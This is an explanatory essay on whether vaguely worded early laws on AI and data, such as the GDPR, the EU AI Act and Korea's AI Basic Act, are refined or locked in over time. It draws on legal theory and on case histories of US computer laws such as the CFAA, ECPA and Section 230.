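# Whether early, vaguely worded AI laws are refined or locked in over time

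## What counts as a vague AI law, and what would refinement or lock-in look like?

Legislators who write the first law on a new technology seldom know how people will use it ten years later, so they often choose broad terms and leave others to supply the detail. The European Union did this for personal data in the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) and for artificial intelligence in the AI Act (2024). South Korea did the same in its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. Broad terms may later be refined or locked in. Refinement makes a law's terms more definite or better suited to the problem. Lock-in occurs when an early legal choice persists because changing it has become difficult or expensive, even where people know of a better one.

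The GDPR's phrase "legitimate interests" is an example of vague wording. Article 6(1)(f) lets a firm process personal data without consent where it needs to do so for such interests, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned override them. Thomas Helbing's *Legitimate Interests (Article 6(1)(f) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, ranks this as the most important open-ended ground for processing in Article 6. The provision contains no list of legitimate interests and no scale for weighing them. *What does Article 6(1)(f) say about legitimate interests?*, guidance on the same words from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, divides the provision into a purpose test, a necessity test and a balancing test. The firm has to do the balancing first, even though it has a stake in the outcome.

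The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models (models able to perform many distinct tasks) that carry "systemic risk". The amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ties that term to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It covers risks that significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach, or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such capabilities. This threshold determines which developers the duties cover, but not which risks they must look for or how much risk is too much.

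Korea's counterpart is "significant impact". In CSET's English translation, the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) defines "high-impact AI" as a system that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and that operates in one of ten listed fields, including energy, drinking water, hiring and lending, or in a field added by presidential decree. This leaves open how large the effect on a loan applicant, for example, must be. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, explains that the draft guidelines weigh how basic the right is and how much the system raises the risk, along with the system's benefits and "social acceptability". Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, still found the high-impact category unclear in July.

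### The three laws

The EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It protects people when others process their data, and it keeps data moving freely between member states. It binds organisations that decide why and how to process personal data and those that process it for them, including firms outside the EU that sell to people there or monitor them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

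The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Its purposes are a single market for AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices outright, puts heavy duties on high-risk AI systems (those for listed sensitive uses or built into regulated products) and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Most duties fall on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it in their work. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is the first set of amendments. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

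Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The act aims both to promote the industry and to establish trust in AI, but it gives more space to promotion. Its longest chapter concerns industrial support, while the main duties on firms occupy Articles 31 to 36, according to the table of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Those duties apply to companies that develop AI and companies that build products on other people's AI, including foreign companies whose systems affect the Korean market. The law firm Cooley notes that a foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local agent once it passes certain thresholds, such as a million average daily users in Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about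 US$20,000), roughly one two-thousandth of the EU AI Act's €35 million maximum.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and delegation

The standard account of legal vagueness comes from a 1958 exchange between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller, which *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but whether a bicycle or a toy car counts is debatable. On this view, general words have a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones. Hart later called this "open texture", a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who meant something more like the possibility of vagueness. It may be clear whether a word applies to every known case, yet unclear whether it applies to a case that nobody foresaw. Waismann's sense matters a good deal for AI, because next year's products may be such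 cases.

Fuller answered that the words of a rule never settle a case on their own, since a reader must also know the rule's purpose. If veterans mounted a working army truck in the park as a memorial, it would clearly be a vehicle, yet it would seem to have nothing to do with the reason for the ban. His example illustrates a defect other than vagueness, because a clear rule can still fit its problem badly.

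*Vagueness and Ambiguity* (2010), an entry in the Legal Theory Lexicon, distinguishes ambiguous texts, which have two or more distinct meanings, from vague ones, whose application is unclear in borderline cases. A text can be both. Korea's threshold for "high-performance" AI is ambiguous because it is set at 10^26 "FLOPs", which can mean either a number of computing operations or a number of operations per second. Lee reads it as a speed, whereas Cooley describes it as the cumulative computation used in training. The word "cumulative" is enough to resolve this ambiguity, but no single word would make "significant impact" precise.

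Legislators may also leave a matter open on purpose and name who will settle it. The leading Korean example is the Constitutional Court's *Regulation for Fair Trade Practices in Newspaper Business Case* (2002), in which a newspaper seller challenged a cap on free copies and gifts of 20% of paid circulation. The Fair Trade Commission had set the cap in a notice, using power it had from a presidential decree, which in turn rested on an Act that only gave examples of unfair practices. The court unanimously upheld all three, reasoning that unfair practices keep changing and that the legislature could neither predict them all nor amend the Act each time. But it required that a reader be able to foresee roughly, from the examples in the Act, what the decree will contain.

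Delegation and vagueness often appear in the same clause. The Korean list of high-impact fields ends with a power to add others by decree, which is delegation, but the additions must have a "significant impact", which is vague. Delegation gives a ministry the job of filling in the law, so it can act before any dispute arises, and critics know whom to blame if it does not. With a vague term such as "legitimate interests", nobody has the job of setting a binding definition until a case reaches a court.

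### Scope, duties, triggers and the frame

A law can be vague in its scope, duties or triggers. Its scope is vague when it is unclear whom or what the law covers, as with "high-impact AI". A duty is vague when a covered firm can't tell how much it must do. For example, the Omnibus on AI requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from providers of systems that could foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A trigger is vague when it is unclear when a duty starts to apply. High-risk systems already on the market when the AI Act's duties begin are largely exempt until their design undergoes a "significant" change, and if a system is updated every few weeks, it may be unclear which update qualifies.

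*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, objects to the Korean Act's broad definitions and blunt triggers. These complaints are separate from vagueness, because a very broad definition can leave no doubt about what it covers, and a blunt trigger is often blunt because it is exact. The paper proposes narrowing "AI system" to systems that raise new governance problems.

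Each law also has a more basic frame, which consists of what it regulates, the event that triggers its duties and the harm it aims to prevent. The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, its duties begin with that processing, and it aims to prevent harm to the people the data describe. The AI Act's high-risk rules regulate systems according to their use, start when a provider puts a system on the market or into service, and aim to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Korea's rules for high-impact AI cover products and services in the listed fields. Better definitions can clarify a vague trigger, but no definition of "placing on the market" will help if the harm arises before a system is placed on the market.

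Lee gives an example. In January 2026, the chatbot Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Korean Act would have required a label on the images and allowed a fine for omitting it, because its rules for generated content target deception about where an image came from. They don't cover the abuse of the person pictured, although a separate Korean criminal law punishes people who make such images to distribute them. EU lawmakers addressed the same problem through the Omnibus on AI, which added systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices.

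### Who can add detail, and with what force

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU amending regulation | Parliament and Council | Binding; can change the frame |
| Ruling of the EU's Court of Justice | Judges, usually at a national court's request | Binding on the meaning of the text |
| Delegated act | European Commission | Binding, but only on non-essential elements |
| Harmonised technical standard | European standards bodies | Voluntary; gives a presumption of compliance |
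| Code of practice (AI Act) | Experts and firms, with the Commission's AI Office | Voluntary; gives no presumption of compliance |
| EU guidance | Commission and data protection regulators | Does not bind courts |
| Korean Act | National Assembly | Binding; can change the frame |
| Enforcement decree | President | Binding within the limits of the Act |
| Ministerial notice | Ministry of Science and ICT | Binding where the Act or decree delegates the point |
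| Korean guidelines | Ministry and its agencies | Non-binding |

The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Korean Legislation System* describes the upper ranks of Korean law, where no lower rule may contradict an Act. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* traces the AI rules from Act to decree to notices to guidelines. A company unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry to confirm it, but the courts have final authority. The Korean Law Information Center, a government service, notes that the Supreme Court makes the final decision on whether a decree or rule violates an Act. Notices formally rank low, among administrative rules that mostly guide officials, but the newspaper case shows that a notice can bind a business if the delegation behind it is valid.

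The two systems therefore fill gaps at different speeds. Korea's executive can issue binding detail on much of its Act by decree. The Commission can do so only where the EU AI Act provides for it, and elsewhere binding detail has to come from an amendment or a court. Codes of practice remain weak instruments. The Omnibus on AI removed the Commission's power to approve them through an implementing act, on the ground that they have "limited legal effect".

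### Signs of refinement and of lock-in

One sign of refinement is a short wait between when a vague term starts to apply and when a binding instrument settles a disputed point about it. That wait began in May 2018 for "legitimate interests", in August 2025 for "systemic risk" and in January 2026 for "high-impact AI". Guidance does not end the wait, because a court may disagree with it. But a quick ruling can cause lock-in if it is mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, when a court resolves a doubt in a legal text, its decision can be conclusive for later cases even if it departs from what the legislature conveyed.

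A second sign of refinement is that regulators disagree less over time. In the EU, one can compare national authorities' decisions on similar facts. In Korea, where DLA Piper finds no single primary supervisor for the Act, the comparison is between the science ministry, the privacy commission and the other agencies with a stake in AI. Less disagreement counts only if regulators keep deciding cases, because they also stop disagreeing about a rule when they stop enforcing it. Amendments that rewrite a duty in response to experience are the most direct evidence of refinement.

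Lock-in is harder to establish, because a frame that stays in place for thirty years may simply work. The evidence is stronger when officials or legislators have acknowledged a problem with the frame, a workable alternative exists, and they reopen the law but keep the old choice because firms, standards bodies or other statutes now depend on it. Amendments that change only dates are a weaker sign. One postponement may only reflect late paperwork, but repeated postponements that leave the disputed terms untouched suggest that nobody is able or willing to reopen the substance.

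### Delay, weakening and refinement

An amendment can do several things to a law at once, and the Omnibus on AI contains an example of each. It delays the duties for high-risk systems in listed sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed this to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. Delay does not clarify any vague terms, though it gives the standards bodies time to do so. It also exempts more systems, because those already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Korea chose another kind of delay, in which the duties apply but the ministry will impose no fines for at least the first year.

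Weakening a law means reducing what it requires. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently well. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators defended the change as better suited to small firms, which would make it a kind of refinement, but the new wording does not specify which measures are enough.

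The new definition of "safety component" is a better example of refinement. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, and the old wording left providers unsure what counted as one. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems that serve only convenience or efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The amended text is more definite and also narrower, as its drafters intended. The narrowing is a loss only if some of the excluded systems turn out to be dangerous.

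The Omnibus on AI's changes for machinery can't be classified yet. The Omnibus takes AI in machines out of most of the AI Act and leaves it to the EU's machinery regulation, on condition that the Commission writes equivalent safety requirements into that regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission does so in full, the rules will have moved closer to the people who know the machines, but if the new requirements are less demanding than those they replace, the change will have weakened the law.

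## Why might vague wording help a law adapt, and why might it not?

Legislators can work out what a law requires themselves or leave that to the people who later apply it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of these two choices. Legislators settle the content of a bright-line rule before anyone acts, while a judge or regulator settles the content of a general standard afterwards, when deciding whether past conduct met it. Rules usually cost more to write, because legislators must do the research in advance. General standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for the officials who judge them. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter, since a rule can be a single number or forty pages long.

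Suppose that a bright-line rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a general standard costs 10 to write and 4 each time. After 30 cases, each has cost 130 in total. After ten cases, the rule has cost 110 and the standard 50, but after a thousand, the rule has cost 1,100 and the standard 4,010. A precise rule is therefore worth writing for a question that comes up often and in much the same form, as it does at banks that score loan applicants with software, but not for one that a handful of frontier AI developers will face a few times a year. The number of cases is not the only consideration, though, because one badly judged case about a very capable model could cost far more than 4.

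The example also assumes that the rule stays useful. If technology overtakes it, legislators must spend another 100 on a new one, so a rule that goes out of date before its thirtieth case never saves enough to cover the cost of writing it. The cost of applying the standard, however, can fall. If courts settle what the words mean by the twentieth case, and each later case then costs 1, the standard's total is 70 + *n*, which is always 30 less than the rule's. This is the best case for vague wording, because legislators spend little while they know little, and the law becomes precise as disputes arise. It depends on disputes reaching a court early and on the court resolving them well.

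### The value of waiting

Legislators can also wait before passing a law. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treated a law as an investment that cannot be recovered if the law turns out badly. According to Fagan and Khan's summary of a later version of the model, lawmakers gain from delay when their spending cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of having the rule is rising and its immediate benefits are small.

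Suppose that the rule costing 100 will be worth 240 if the technology develops as legislators expect and nothing if it does not, with even odds. Passing it now is worth 20 on average (half of 240, less 100). If legislators wait a year, they lose 20 of the benefit but learn how the technology has developed, and they write the rule only if it will be useful. Waiting is then worth 60 on average (half of 120, which is 240 less 20 and 100). If a vague law costs 10 and, for simplicity, brings the same benefits, passing it now is worth 110 and waiting is worth 105, so passing it now is better.

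In *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, Obidzinski and Deffains (2006) reached a general form of this result, that lawmakers gain more by waiting to pass a law the more precise it is. They treat imprecision as flexibility that lets lawmakers act early without risking much on a forecast. In the invented numbers, however, only the cost of writing the law is at risk. If firms also spend money complying with an early law, a mistake is no longer cheap, even if the law is vague.

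Writers on AI have drawn different advice from this reasoning. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, recommends that regulators take into account the flexibility they keep by holding their authority in reserve. A working paper from the Harvard Kennedy School treats regulation as an investment that governments can delay, expand, revise or abandon, if they monitor the results and are willing to reopen their decisions. That condition is the weak point, because the option to revise a law has no value if nobody will use it.

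### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting also has a drawback, which the British historian of science David Collingridge described in 1980 as the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Once everybody knew about the pollution, changing the car meant changing the many other technologies that had come to depend on it.

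Collingridge advised policymakers to prefer decisions that can be corrected quickly and cheaply. A vague law looks like such a decision, since legislators take authority over the technology while it is easy to control and leave the details until they know more. Croy objects that keeping a decision correctable costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out that kind of prediction, but Croy answers that some effects are easier to predict than others. It was much easier to forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 than those of the car in 1908.

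The same objection applies to vague statutes, because legislators still have to guess which parts of a law will need broad wording. For example, they may leave the word "appropriate" open in a duty but misjudge the event that should trigger the duty and define that event too rigidly.

Governments have controlled new technologies better than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and rejects the extreme claim that control always fails. Governments did well where the way a technology causes harm was already familiar, as with the pollutants from a new kind of engine, and where a few competent organisations could build precaution into equipment and routine, as in civil aviation. They had more trouble with newly discovered ways of causing harm, with risks that depend on how people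 respond to a technology, and with capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI has each of these difficult features to some degree. Even in the easier cases control came late. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up.

### How early choices become hard to reverse

The case for lock-in starts from what economists call increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The mix can settle at almost any ratio, and early draws influence that ratio far more than later ones.

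Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce such a process: high set-up costs, learning, coordination and self-fulfilling expectations. All of them can arise around a technology law. A compliance system is expensive to build, so a firm spreads the cost by continuing to use it. Staff and lawyers become expert in the law as it stands. Firms, auditors and regulators all benefit from reading a term the way the others do. People who expect the law to last plan accordingly, which makes it more likely to last.

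Pierson argues that politics corrects such errors less well than markets do. A firm with a better product can take customers from a rival, but nobody can set up a competing data protection law in the same country. It is also hard to measure how well a policy works. Politicians who change a policy face the drawbacks now, while the benefits go to their successors. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, is said to have dismissed the long-term finances of the US pension system as "some other guy's problem". Legislators may also deliberately make a law hard to change so that their opponents cannot undo it.

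In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway argues that because judges follow precedent, an early ruling shapes how lawyers argue later cases, and the order in which cases arrive can affect what the doctrine becomes. *The Path Dependence of the Law* adds that precedent may hide the need for change. Judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decision, so they may not notice that conditions have changed. Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for changing a rule depends on how many other parts of the law rest on it, though he accepts that law sometimes breaks with its past. Hathaway wrote about common-law systems, where precedent is binding. The EU's Court of Justice is not formally bound by its earlier rulings, but it seldom departs from them.

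A second invented example shows how these costs can rule out a correction. Suppose legislators find a better frame for an existing law, one that would save 20 a year for ten years, or 200 in total. Rewriting the law costs 50, and refitting the compliance systems firms built around the old frame costs another 30 for each year since enactment.

| Years since enactment | Cost of correction | Saving | Net gain |
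|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 200 | 120 |
| 3 | 140 | 200 | 60 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 7 | 260 | 200 | −60 |

After year five, correcting the law is no longer worthwhile, even though the new frame's advantage over the old one is the same as it was at the start. Legislators who keep the old frame in year seven are making a sensible decision, but the law is still locked in.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the technology spreads and the better frame saves 40 a year, correction is worthwhile until late in year twelve. If firms replace their compliance systems every four years anyway, refitting never costs more than 120, so correction is always worthwhile. Short political horizons make correction less attractive. A government that counts only the next four years of savings, 80 in all, breaks even if it corrects in year one and sees a loss if it corrects later.

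Pierson thinks it is misleading to call the cost of refitting compliance systems a sunk cost, a term economists use for past spending that should not influence the next decision. A working system continues to produce benefits, and replacing it takes new money, so it is rational for firms and legislators to take the existing system into account.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that lock-in matters much. They argue that if nobody could have chosen better with the information available, the outcome is not really inefficient, and if somebody could have, investors who stood to gain would usually have backed the better option. Pierson replies that the second argument does not carry over from markets to law, because nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for it. The first argument is a fair defence of the legislators, but the law's flaws still affect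 the people who live under it.

In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) complains that the concept has grown to cover almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns. Pierson himself notes that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as the British government did with the metric system. That worked because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting people to do it at the same time. Legislators who amend a law before firms have built much around it are in a similar position.

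### When broad words stretch

Broad wording works best for a new technology when the harm stays the same and only the means of causing it change. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) points out that Sweden's Contracts Act of 1915 still works. The Act deals with how people express an intention to make an agreement, which they still do when they click a button on a website.

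Vague wording can fail to help a law adapt when a new technology fits the law's words but not the reason for them. Suppose a law requires "appropriate" testing of a system before sale, and sellers then begin to update their systems every week after sale. Courts could spend years refining the word "appropriate" by deciding how many tests a seller must run, who may run them and what records to keep. The duty would become clearer, but none of these rulings would cover the weekly updates. Firms would also hire staff and buy software to comply with each ruling, which would make a later correction more expensive. Refining a law's details can therefore help lock in its basic approach.

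Vagueness can also delay lock-in. Firms that do not know what a term means may put off building anything to comply with it, which keeps a later correction cheap. How long the delay lasts depends on who first supplies a meaning, and often the firms do so themselves. Vagueness may also weaken the political pressure to rewrite a law. Legislators face pressure to change a numerical limit that has become absurd, but a court can often stretch a vague term to cover the most notorious case.

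### Technology neutrality

European policymakers have long relied on technology neutrality, a principle that favours broad wording. It means regulating the uses and effects of a technology without naming it or prescribing the means. An emissions trading system is neutral in this sense because it rewards firms for cutting carbon and leaves them to decide how. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, traces the principle in EU law to a 2002 directive on telecommunications. That directive's framework coped with most later changes in the industry, though EU legislators became less committed to neutrality over time. The known drawbacks of neutrality include less legal certainty, ambiguous application and higher enforcement costs.

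Ojanen doubts that technology neutrality suits AI as well as it suited telephone networks. A network has a clear purpose, but a general-purpose model does not. A model's size and design also affect how risky it is, so a law that ignores them leaves out useful evidence. Neutral rules can also strengthen lock-in by favouring whichever technology already dominates. Ojanen analysed nine policy documents, including the AI Act, and concluded that the Act's departures from neutrality, such as its separate rules for general-purpose models, made it significantly more future-proof. This is evidence about how legislators drafted the Act, not how it has worked, since the rules for those models began to apply only in August 2025. However, a threshold based on computing power may go out of date sooner than the neutral text around it.

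The Act's early history gives Ojanen some support. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with a broad definition of AI. Larsson and colleagues recount that researchers at Stanford proposed the term "foundation models" four months later. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had 100 million visitors within two months. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed extensive transparency duties for foundation models, and by January 2024 the draft referred to general-purpose AI models. The broad definition had not been enough, and legislators had to write new provisions. No firm yet had to comply with the old text, so this matches a correction at year zero in the second example, when the only cost is the 50 for rewriting.

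Writing before the Act was adopted, Larsson and colleagues were more concerned with the burden flexibility places on people who must obey the law. Advocates of flexible law point to the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to move faster than legislation. An older tradition holds that law exists partly to be predictable. The sociologist Vilhelm Aubert, for example, counted securing people's expectations among its main tasks. Larsson and colleagues treat fixity and flexibility as two ends of a scale. Voluntary codes, delegated and implementing acts, harmonised technical standards and the Commission's powers over "systemic risk" thresholds all move the AI Act towards the flexible end. The researchers accept that a law on such a fast-moving subject needs some flexibility, but warn that flexibility makes the law less predictable and so harder to trust.

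That loss is part of the higher cost per case in the first example, because firms have to follow the Commission and the standards bodies as well as the statute. None of these devices can change the AI Act's essential elements, so the Act is flexible mostly in its details, and those elements can still become locked in.

### The case for passing fewer laws

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, agrees that general wording lasts, and concludes that legislators should usually leave new technology to existing law. He argues that the ordinary law of injury, contract and crime applies to new machines as it did to old ones, so fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. He finds that new technologies, from the printing press to video games, have repeatedly prompted wonder, then fear, then legislation. The resulting laws tend to favour established companies, because firms such as Google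 and Facebook are better organised than the public to shape them. Legislators also lack the local and fast-changing knowledge that detailed rules require. He also describes "ossification" in US agencies, where procedure has made rules so slow and risky to write or revise that officials turn to guidance and informal enforcement.

Dickinson objects to laws written for a particular technology, whether vague or precise, so his argument would count against the AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act even if they defined every term. The Grok episode in Korea gives his argument some support, because a separate criminal law covered abuse that the AI Basic Act did not. EU legislators, however, dealt with the same problem by amending the AI Act.

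Judge-made law can lock in too. Hathaway's argument was about common-law courts, the institution on which Dickinson relies. Judges who apply defamation law to chatbots are also making early choices with little information, and later judges will tend to follow them. Ordinary liability also mostly acts after somebody has been harmed, and Ojanen cites a warning by Liu and others that reactive, piecemeal rules treat the symptoms of AI's risks but not the causes. Collingridge's example of the car also shows that a technology becomes entrenched while the legislature waits.

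*Radical Optionality* proposes a middle course in which governments first build strong regulators with flexible powers and access to information, and decide on most restrictions later. This would reduce the risk of locking in a bad framing early, although someone must still decide whom the regulators may question and about what.

Dickinson's argument is strongest where the harm is familiar and money can compensate for it, as with much consumer deception. It is weaker for new harms, because courts have few precedents to extend, and for irreversible harms, because damages come too late.

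### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts predict that vague laws will last a long time, so a law's survival is not enough to show which account is right. They differ on whether the law adapts during that time.

| What to look for | If vague wording helps a law adapt | If early choices lock in |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the frame | They follow evidence of a poor fit, even many years after enactment | They come in the first few years or not at all, while changes to the detail continue |
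| Court rulings | Later rulings correct earlier ones as judges learn more | Later rulings elaborate on earlier ones and leave their premises alone |
| A new technology that the law did not foresee | Courts and regulators apply the old terms in ways that serve the law's purpose | They apply the old terms with odd results, or legislators pass a separate law and leave the old one in place |
| Firms that opposed the law at first | They accept a better frame when legislators offer one | They defend the old frame, because they have paid to comply with it |

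A single law can fit both columns if its duties adapt while its frame stays fixed. The strongest evidence against lock-in would be a legislature replacing the frame of an established law after firms had built their systems around it. Dickinson's argument also implies that laws written for one technology should age worse than general laws, however vague or precise their wording.

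## What became of earlier vague technology laws?

The EU AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act are too new to show what happens to vague terms over decades, so five of the six laws below are older laws on computers and data, passed between 1986 and 2002. The sixth is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which legislators rewrote before its requirements took effect.

### One small word in a hacking law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access". Congress defined the second phrase as using permitted access to get or change information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain or alter", but it never defined authorization. A stranger who guessed a password clearly broke the law, but it was unclear whether an employee did so by looking up a record out of curiosity, or a customer by ignoring a website's terms of service.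 Kerr (2021), a law professor who had urged the Supreme Court to adopt a narrow reading, recalls in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* that for years nobody really knew.

Federal appeals courts, each of which covers a region of the country, disagreed about what the law prohibited. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) counts at least four that let prosecutors charge people who used information for a forbidden purpose, and at least three that allowed charges only against people who had accessed data that was off limits to them. The same search of an employer's database could therefore be a federal crime in Florida but not in California.

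Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. On 3 June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three. The majority relied on the word "so" in the definition, reading it as "by using a computer that he is authorized to access". Van Buren was entitled to get the plate records that way, so his motive did not matter. The government's reading would have let any limit in a contract or workplace policy define a crime. The majority compared the law to a set of gates, each either open or closed to a given user. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that a person allowed to enter land for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another.

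The ruling came 35 years after the Act and settled only part of the question. In a footnote, the majority declined to say whether only technical barriers can put information off limits or whether written policies can too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire at work. Breaking a rule that limits computers to business use is not a crime under the Act, but opening a games folder that the employer has put off limits might be. Kerr thinks the Court at least directed judges to the right question.

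Congress has extended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to any computer connected to the internet, but it has kept the 1986 definition of the offence as a kind of entry. That definition now applies to AI agents that log in to websites for their users. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser agent that shops on Amazon. Amazon withdrew its permission, and in March 2026 a federal trial court ordered Perplexity to stop. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the judge held that the users' consent could not replace Amazon's. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that an appeals court lifted the order on 4 August because the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers.

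ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that earlier disputes over automated visits to websites mostly concerned whether a company had permission, while this one concerned who had accessed the site. In thirty-five years of argument about authorization, the meaning of "access" had received little attention. Stockopedia reported that one judge at the June hearing called the case difficult because the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, so the final ruling may differ. The court's reading suits a law against break-ins, since users are entitled to enter their own accounts, but it gives Amazon little control over the software that enters with them.

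### A precise rule that aged badly

Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986. Its best-known flaw is a bright-line rule that required police to get a warrant for email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. They could get older messages with a subpoena, or with a court order that demands less evidence than a warrant. This made some sense at the time, because storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail, so a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Once webmail let people keep everything, the rule gave most of a person's archive the weaker protection.

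A court dealt with the problem 24 years after the Act passed, in 2010. In *United States v. Warshak*, investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a supplement seller's emails without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that people reasonably expect their email to stay private, as they do with letters and phone calls. It ruled that the Act violated the Constitution to the extent that it allowed such searches without a warrant. The court still let prosecutors use the evidence because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

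The decision binds federal courts in only four states, but the large email providers began to demand warrants everywhere. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that there was no principled basis for the 180-day distinction. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to remove it, but the Senate did not pass the bill, so the distinction stayed in the statute.

This comes close to lock-in, since officials admitted the defect and a workable replacement was ready. But technology companies had lobbied for the change, so their compliance costs were not the obstacle. Some of the resistance came from civil regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which cannot obtain warrants and did not want to lose their other way of getting old emails. *Warshak* had also removed most of the practical harm, which probably made changing the law seem less urgent.

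The Act also contains vague terms, and these have worked no better. The warrant rule covers messages in "electronic storage", and courts disagree about whether that includes an opened email left on the server. The Ninth Circuit held in 2004 that it could, while South Carolina's highest court held the opposite in 2012.

### A fast answer that lasted

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post. It bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Under American defamation law, distributors such as bookshops are liable only if they know or should know that they are selling something defamatory. Section 230 does not mention distributors, so its wording left open whether a service could be liable for a defamatory post after ignoring a complaint about it.

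In November 1997, 21 months after Section 230 became law, *Zeran v. America Online* settled whether it protected a service that had received a complaint about a post. Someone had posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home phone number. He received a flood of abusive calls and sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts. The Fourth Circuit ruled that distributors are a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after he had complained. It reasoned that if a complaint created liability, services would have to make a quick legal judgment about each one and would usually delete the post.

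Other appeals courts adopted this reading, and websites that depend on user posts developed under it. The Supreme Court first took up Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, but decided the case without interpreting the law. Congress made one notable exception, for sex trafficking, in 2018, but larger changes have stalled. In December 2025, ten senators from both parties introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal the protection two years after enactment. Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026) reports that senators of both parties criticised Section 230 at a hearing the following March but mostly stopped short of supporting full repeal. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, describes the debate in Congress as "endlessly stuck in the mud".

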